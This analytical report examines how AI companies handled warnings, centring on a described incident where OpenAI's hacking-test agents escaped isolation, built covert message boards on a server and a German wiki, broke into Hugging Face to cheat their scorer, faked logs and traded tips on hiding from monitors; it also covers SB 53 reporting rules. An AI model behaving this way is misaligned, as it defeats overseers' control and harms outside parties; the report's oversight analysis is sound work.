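A private briefing to the government would probably not have stopped him. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release. OpenAI was reporting a decision it had already made. The administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release, and companies didn't yet know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. If the release had gone ahead, a briefing could still have helped, because officials could have told hospitals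 and banks to prepare. But a company that wants to avoid objections can skip a voluntary briefing.

A company can end a restricted release like Glasswing whenever it wants. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and one of its product managers described the approach to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". The temporary delay still helped, because it gave Glasswing's participants more time to fix their software. It did little to reduce the risk that the model would misbehave inside Anthropic, where staff were already using it widely.

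The threshold would have been the hardest of the three to ignore, because OpenAI had published it. To ignore it, the chief executive would have had to dispute the test results, overrule the advisory group or change the framework. The framework gives him considerable discretion. He or his delegate appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic had shown in February that a company could escape a commitment to pause by rewriting its policy before the commitment applied.

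Overruling the group would at least leave a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The board could then reverse the decision, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board or its safety committee that the chief executive has rejected the group's advice. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, so it might find out by asking. A threshold would probably have restrained a chief executive who was reluctant to overrule the group, but it could have stopped one who was determined to do so only if somebody had alerted the board in time.

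### Whether the warnings were marketing

Some people suspected that the companies were advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, quoted a sceptic who said Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by describing a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The sceptic also found the test conditions and the role of human helpers unclear. Marcus himself cautioned that an AI system doesn't need human-level general intelligence to cause harm.

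The suspicion is reasonable, because a claim that a model can break into every major browser will frighten officials but also interest companies that buy security software. Warnings can also influence regulation, and large developers can afford compulsory tests much more easily than small ones. IAPS responded to Mythos by urging policymakers to treat AI hacking as a national security risk, and by August the US administration was briefing selected companies on its plans for testing models.

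Holding back a product costs money. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned customers its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million in credits.

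These costs are real but hard to measure. A credit costs Anthropic only the computing that the credit covers, which is probably less than what it charges customers. Astra had no public release date before the August announcement, so outsiders can't calculate how much revenue OpenAI lost by delaying it. Four weeks of attention before a launch might even have increased demand.

A better test is whether the companies' alarming claims were true, and outside evidence supports much of what they said. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both found that Mythos Preview was a substantial advance, although Epoch AI was less sure about its ability to find flaws. Irregular found that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. OpenAI also published Irregular's evidence of Astra's limits and its own finding that Astra had become harder to monitor, neither of which would help sell the model.

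Even so, a warning can be both accurate and good for business. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had published an explainer about Mythos that some people considered alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on that question. Officials who share this doubt will discount the next warning, even if it is more serious. Companies could reduce this problem by having an external evaluator confirm an alarming result before they announce it, though this would take time that defenders might need.

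The claim that the companies wanted favourable rules is harder to test, because their lobbying is mostly private. The timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra delay could support it, since OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when appearing responsible would have been useful. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also due to open the company's annual developer conference that day. If OpenAI had mainly wanted publicity, he could have used the speech to introduce the new model.

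## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's caution over Astra came a few weeks after it had failed to prevent a break-in by its own AI agents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took control of some of its servers and copied private data and code, mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

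An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was running these agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published on 26 August, some of its staff had seen agents break both restrictions weeks earlier. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the agents were communicating.

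### What the agents did and what OpenAI knew

Much of the trouble involved Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with approved software. The agents learned to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the server | No sign that anyone noticed |
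| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the server |
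| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Were again targeting OpenAI's own network | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
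| 20–21 July | | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

### The team that saw the first signs

The May signal reached what OpenAI calls "an internal team". OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what its members concluded, whether they could stop the work, or whom they told. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers told investigators these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, although the researchers may have worked this out only after the break-in.

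On 26 May, agents also used six login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public, and ran a small program on the company's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, and it doesn't say when its staff discovered the May activity. If they knew at the time, they could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

### The alert on 27 June

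The on-call staff who received the June alert knew more. They traced the network probing to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, and the omission matters most here. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off alarms. They may not have known that agents had taken over the server the day before, a problem that better information would fix. They may also have been reluctant to interrupt colleagues' research, which better information would not change.

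It is also unclear how much authority the on-call staff had. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else, perhaps the researchers running the test, made the final decision. The on-call staff could at least have recommended a halt. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone passed their finding about the message board to someone more senior.

### The response on 5 July

A week later, the agents used the server so heavily that it went down, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had administrator control. Within about a day, they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator control and put a replacement server into service.

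The leaders responsible for this response had the authority to shut systems down, and their teams used it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen activity on it nearly six weeks earlier.

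Without that information, the leaders could reasonably treat the problem as a faulty server. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. The model behind most of the later attack had been in training while agents could use the old board, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of testing resuming, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

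Anyone who knew about the old board could have asked what would stop the agents from building another. That question was about the models as well as the server, and someone would have had to answer it before restarting the tests. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July, the day after responders discovered the takeover. Security teams know how to report a software flaw and whom to tell. OpenAI had no equally familiar procedure for reporting that agents in separate tests were working together, and it later wrote that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

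### How OpenAI discovered the break-in

Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data.

The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came at 12.03 pm UTC on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 5.37 pm. In that time, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Even a correct alert can therefore come too late if nobody acts until the investigation is finished.

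On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and OpenAI's server had appeared in its evidence. OpenAI's message helped explain the attack but came a week too late to stop it.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described regular briefings for the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. It hasn't said whether the committee knew about the June alert or the server takeover before the break-in.

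OpenAI was also slow to stop the models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the main model and related models, but on 29 July staff found another version and shut that down too.

### The emails to executives

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

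These emails came closer to meeting the four tests of an explicit warning than anything in OpenAI's technical report. They reached people who could act, and they arrived in time. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives answered and gave a reason for going ahead. If the employees' account is right, the executives rejected the warning, which calls for a different remedy from a warning that never arrived.

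The published account doesn't establish whether the employees, who spoke anonymously, estimated the danger, asked for a specific control, or knew about the message board. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. OpenAI employees also told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved.

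The employees were right about the monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not been running them on the tests that led to the attack. The executives had a general complaint about monitoring, while the internal team and the on-call staff had examples that would have made it much harder to dismiss. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the examples reached the executives.

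### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

OpenAI invited two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and a few refused. Agents generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but those that joined did so because they expected it to help the group.

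METR also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scorer would judge their methods, not to steal the solutions, as OpenAI first thought in July. The agents could already produce the answers. They believed the scorer would disqualify cheats, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. According to METR, those instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness in each target, which makes it harder to argue that the agents simply followed a loosely worded request.

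The evidence about the agents is strong. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' original reasoning, and estimated that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have detected lying.

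The investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI. OpenAI had planned only one, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back and gave them far more transcripts. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The terms also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The investigators therefore couldn't check the claim that the leaders had not known about the message board. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate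 key findings, but hasn't said whether that claim was one of them.

Nolan (2026) collected several objections to the terms of the inquiry in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage was gone and investigators had only days to read thousands of pages. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI about the "limited scope". David Krueger, who teaches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, argued that METR depends on OpenAI for future access and so has to stay on good terms with it.

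METR partly confirmed Krueger's point. It disclosed that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI could have invited nobody, and the public would then know much less about the agents. But relying on invitations means outsiders can investigate only what the company agrees to show them.

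In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) were more frightened by the limits of METR's inquiry than by its findings. Those limits weakened its account of OpenAI's staff more than its account of the agents. METR spoke to nine researchers, but its terms didn't allow it to judge how OpenAI had responded. The bodies that investigated the shuttle accidents, by contrast, could question managers about who had known what.

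### The German wiki

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming, as another message board. OpenAI's technical report did not mention this episode. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) dated it to May.

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents that shared advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. People outside OpenAI could therefore see the agents communicating weeks before the attack, though the moderators may not have understood what they were deleting.

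The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI. Nightingale took this as evidence that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. The inference is plausible, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. If staff found the wiki before 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after learning that agents had organised themselves in public. If they found it afterwards, it gave them no early warning.

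Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover pressure from executives. If the employees had known for weeks by early September, some of them probably knew before OpenAI published its account on 26 August.

OpenAI described the wiki episode as similar to cases it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. Anyone could edit the wiki, so using it was less serious than taking over Hugging Face's servers. On 28 July OpenAI had said that it had found nothing else of comparable "severity or scale", and the wiki episode doesn't necessarily contradict that. But the episode should have appeared in a report about how agents learned to communicate without permission, because it showed that they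 also did so outside OpenAI's own server.

More cases followed, and by the end of September the Times had counted more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions, including attempts to enter US government websites.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed the first three of four break-ins by its models nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The models had reached real systems because a simulation was set up incorrectly. OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier, and many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that they were attacking a real company. Anthropic's cases are therefore weaker evidence that its models will knowingly cross a boundary, though the organisations they broke into were still harmed.

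Meta and Google have also disclosed that their most capable systems left test environments and attacked other computers, as 杨 reports. None of the three companies knew about the attacks while they were happening. Monitoring was evidently a problem across the industry, and METR noted that agents from other companies had also set up improvised message boards.

OpenAI had the most incidents that its own staff classed as concerning. Its models might behave worse, or the company might look harder for incidents and admit more of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security controls and careless training. He didn't think other companies were much better.

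### Whether staff could have recognised the signals

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Those signs are easier to recognize in a report that lists them in order than among the other alerts OpenAI's staff handled in May and June. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many other alerts there were, or how many turned out to be harmless.

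Cheating by models was also familiar to OpenAI, which describes it as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. A researcher who had fixed many such cases might treat one more as routine, much as NASA's engineers got used to scorched O-rings. OpenAI trains some models to work together, so messages between agents wouldn't look suspicious in themselves. ExploitGym requires agents to hack, so its users would expect some alarms.

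These points make it understandable that nobody predicted an attack on another company, but they are less convincing as reasons for not reporting what staff had already seen. OpenAI had intended these agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Staff had seen the agents break both restrictions and could have reported this without estimating a probability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the findings, reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to fool the automatic scorer. They discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, so a person or monitor reading it would have had a good chance of noticing the plans.

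The May sighting was worth reporting to the security team, though it wasn't yet a reason to expect an attack. By 27 June the on-call staff had grounds to pause the test, because they knew that agents built to find security flaws, with some safeguards switched off, were using a server to reach other systems. A short pause was possible, since OpenAI interrupted the same kind of testing for about two days in July.

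OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a post published the same day it wrote that they "should" have. "Should" is better supported, because by 5 July the company had the facts it needed, spread among people who had apparently not put them together.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", as did one of the investigators in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Perhaps the rest of the industry should treat it as a warning, but it had already harmed Hugging Face.

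### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and promised to add rules for models that act against their developers' intentions. The table lists what each change might have done on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when the on-call staff had already found the message board.

| Change | Status on 26 August | Likely effect on 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | In development | Leaders would probably have heard, because unauthorised contact between agents is a planned trigger |
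| Named teams for each kind of incident | Planned | Specialists in model behaviour might have joined the security staff |
| Clear authority to halt work and approve a restart | Planned | A known person would have had to decide whether to continue |
| A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In use with the expanded monitoring | The test would have stopped, if the alert had counted as severe |
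| Automatic shutdown if staff do not respond | In development | None, because staff did respond |

OpenAI lists most of these under the heading "Changes made", although many of the sentences under it describe things the company "will" do or "is developing". The expanded monitoring was further along, and by late August OpenAI required it for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

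OpenAI calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor. The next group of agents may behave differently, and Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

On 27 June the existing monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified the source, but the test carried on, so a better monitor would not have solved the problem. The 30-minute rule is the most valuable change because it requires staff to pause the activity once they confirm that an alert is real. In June they could confirm an alert and still recommend carrying on.

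The rule still depends on which alerts count as severe. If OpenAI sets the threshold too high, another message board might fall below it. If the threshold is too low, researchers will face constant interruptions and press for exceptions. The promised severity framework should settle this, but it was unfinished in August.

The changes also deal mainly with the people who respond to incidents. OpenAI promised to specify which security and safety teams must take part, but it did not say in its description of the new rules when anyone must tell the chief executive or the board. The rules should get an alert about a single test to the right engineers much faster, but they would help an employee much less if the concern was that the whole testing programme lacked proper monitoring, as it was for the two who emailed the executives.

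Later events offer only indirect evidence that the changes work. The training pause and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra in September suggest that worrying findings reached someone who could act on them. But delaying a release doesn't show that on-call staff now pause a test within 30 minutes, or that they use a severity level to determine whom to tell. OpenAI could show this by publishing how many severe alerts it has had since August, how many led to a pause, and how long each pause took to begin.

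## What the law requires companies to tell governments

California law requires AI companies to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

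The law, SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident". The table compares the law's four kinds of incident, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with what happened in July. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
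|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | The agents copied data and code, and nobody was injured | No |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Autonomous cyberattacks are among the listed causes, but the damage was far smaller | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured | No |
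| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The agents hid some of what they did | Arguable |

### The category that might have applied

The fourth category applies, even if there is no victim, when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's safeguards. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined each condition shortly after the break-in.

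They weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet published evidence that the agents tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence came on 26 August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But Redwood Research found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, so fooling it might still count as deceiving OpenAI.

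SB 53's exception for tests is easier to interpret. It applies to tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena disagreed, and their interpretation fits the text better.

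The third condition is the hardest to meet, and a reasonable official could have decided either way. Arnold and Llerena thought that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage fell far short of a disaster that kills 50 people. But agents had carried out an autonomous cyberattack for days without OpenAI noticing, and the law lists such attacks as a possible cause of catastrophe.

Snow answered 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, so Cal OES had to judge whether the agents had been deceptive before most of the evidence was public. Arnold and Llerena identify this as a flaw in the law, because a company may need to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it must report it. The state wants reports partly to learn what such investigations find.

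Even lawmakers had an incomplete account of the rule. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out deception, the only category that might have applied.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments narrowed the law by limiting loss of control and unauthorised access to cases that result in death or bodily injury. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Wiener has an obvious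 interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

A report under SB 53 would have added little in this case. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to file the report, or until about 4 August. It announced the incident publicly on 21 July, in more detail than the law requires. The duty to report matters more when a company would prefer not to disclose an incident.

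### How the reporting rules compare

New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own rules. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives the European deadlines and compares New York's RAISE Act with SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the act's revenue threshold and fines.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
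|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models offered in the EU, normally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
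| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| What can follow | Cal OES can pass the report to other parts of government, and the attorney general can sue over violations for up to $1 million each | The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation | The European Commission can demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company |
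| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena say it defines a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws, so a similar break-in next year could fall outside all three. The Illinois law's main innovation is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

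The July break-in probably fits the European list better, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable there even if nobody is injured. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter of the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Meta has not, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Code also requires much more detail than SB 53. A company must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must include the root cause and the chain of events, so a company in OpenAI's position would have to explain the earlier signs as well as the attack.

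OpenAI's on-call staff identified the agents' message board on 27 June. If all three laws had required OpenAI to report this, the report would have been due by 30 June in New York, by 2 July under the EU's five-day deadline, and by 12 July in California, the second day of the break-in. None of the laws clearly covers such a discovery, so even the shortest deadline would not have produced a warning in June.

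A quick report also has to reach someone who can act on it. The European Commission is a decision maker because it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Cal OES has no such power under SB 53. It could have told the governor or the FBI about the agents, but it couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the test.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company with a very powerful model would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

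### Telling the state about a danger in advance

An incident report describes something that has already happened. California's 24-hour rule covers imminent risks, but only those posed by a critical safety incident. If a company's engineers expect a model to cause a fatal accident next week but nothing has gone wrong yet, the company has no critical safety incident to report, so the rule doesn't require it to tell anyone.

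SB 53 does require one kind of forecast. Every three months, or on another schedule they choose, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers submit these summaries through the same secure portal as incident reports, but as a separate type of report. A company could use a summary to say that it was about to test hacking agents with some safeguards switched off, and that its monitoring did not cover those tests.

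It is unclear whether a California official who read an alarming summary of internal risk could show it to anyone able to act on it. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the attorney general to send incident reports and reports from employees to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries. Cal OES must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and its annual public report will cover only incidents.

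This secrecy is sensible in that companies will probably write more frankly if they don't expect Congress or a competitor to read the summaries. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the federal government would normally lead on threats to national security, and they find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information. The legislature could let Cal OES share the summaries on the same confidential terms that already apply to incident reports.

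SB 53 also leaves the content of a summary largely up to the company. The company doesn't have to state a probability or ask the state for anything, and Cal OES doesn't have to reply. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it has carried out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model, and it can use a system card to meet this requirement. Because the developer can wait until release to publish, the law ensures that the public gets a record but doesn't give officials time to respond beforehand.

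### The complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes, though the company chooses most of the rules in it. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI in two complaints of breaking this requirement.

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

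Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had clarified this in the system card published with the model, and said its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also noted that an older, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks of autonomous work.

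OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with how it treated the rest of the evidence. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for hacking, but treated it as High anyway. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but there it relied on substitute tests and left out the safeguards. A cautious company would have applied the same standard to both abilities.

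OpenAI may still have complied with the law. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If the clarification was really a change, OpenAI may have announced it in time. But the 30-day period also allows a company to reinterpret an inconvenient rule just as it finishes a model the rule was meant to restrain.

The second complaint came in September, after the release of Astra. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In the framework, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or Astra, and alleged at least three violations.

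OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The company said its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work and that the newer document explained how this work met legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

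OpenAI had done some of the relevant work by testing whether Astra would attack the security systems around it. But it hadn't published the tier, which determines the precautions the company must take under the May framework, so the complaint is about more than a missing label. It also seems stronger than the February complaint because it depends less on interpreting an unclear sentence.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Midas Project's complaints fit that prediction, though they also show a benefit of the law. Outsiders could find the missing tiers only because OpenAI had published a promise to assign them.

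A fine would be small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably harm the company more than the fine.

### Whether a ban on misleading statements produces candour

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage companies from giving reassurances they know are wrong. If a company's staff think a danger has grown, repeating last year's rating of "very low" becomes legally risky, particularly because an employee could give the internal figures to the attorney general.

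But the ban may also encourage the kind of hedging already common in system cards. Suppose a company's staff estimate the chance of a catastrophe at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. If the company publishes "less than 1 in 1,000", the 1 in 50 estimate could become evidence against it. If it publishes "low", an investigator would first have to establish what "low" meant.

The law exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The company in the example could therefore publish the whole range, explain that it came from staff judgements, and have a good defence if the estimates proved wrong. Publishing only "low" might be riskier than it looks, since it could mislead readers about how worried some staff were. But lawyers may still prefer vague wording until a court has interpreted the exemption.

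Frameworks create a similar incentive. In February, OpenAI defended itself by pointing to ambiguous wording. In September, the Midas Project could easily check its specific promise to assign tiers. A company that wanted to avoid such complaints would write a vaguer framework. New York's law, which requires more detailed frameworks, should make this harder.

### Investigations after the break-in

Governments had other ways to demand information. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

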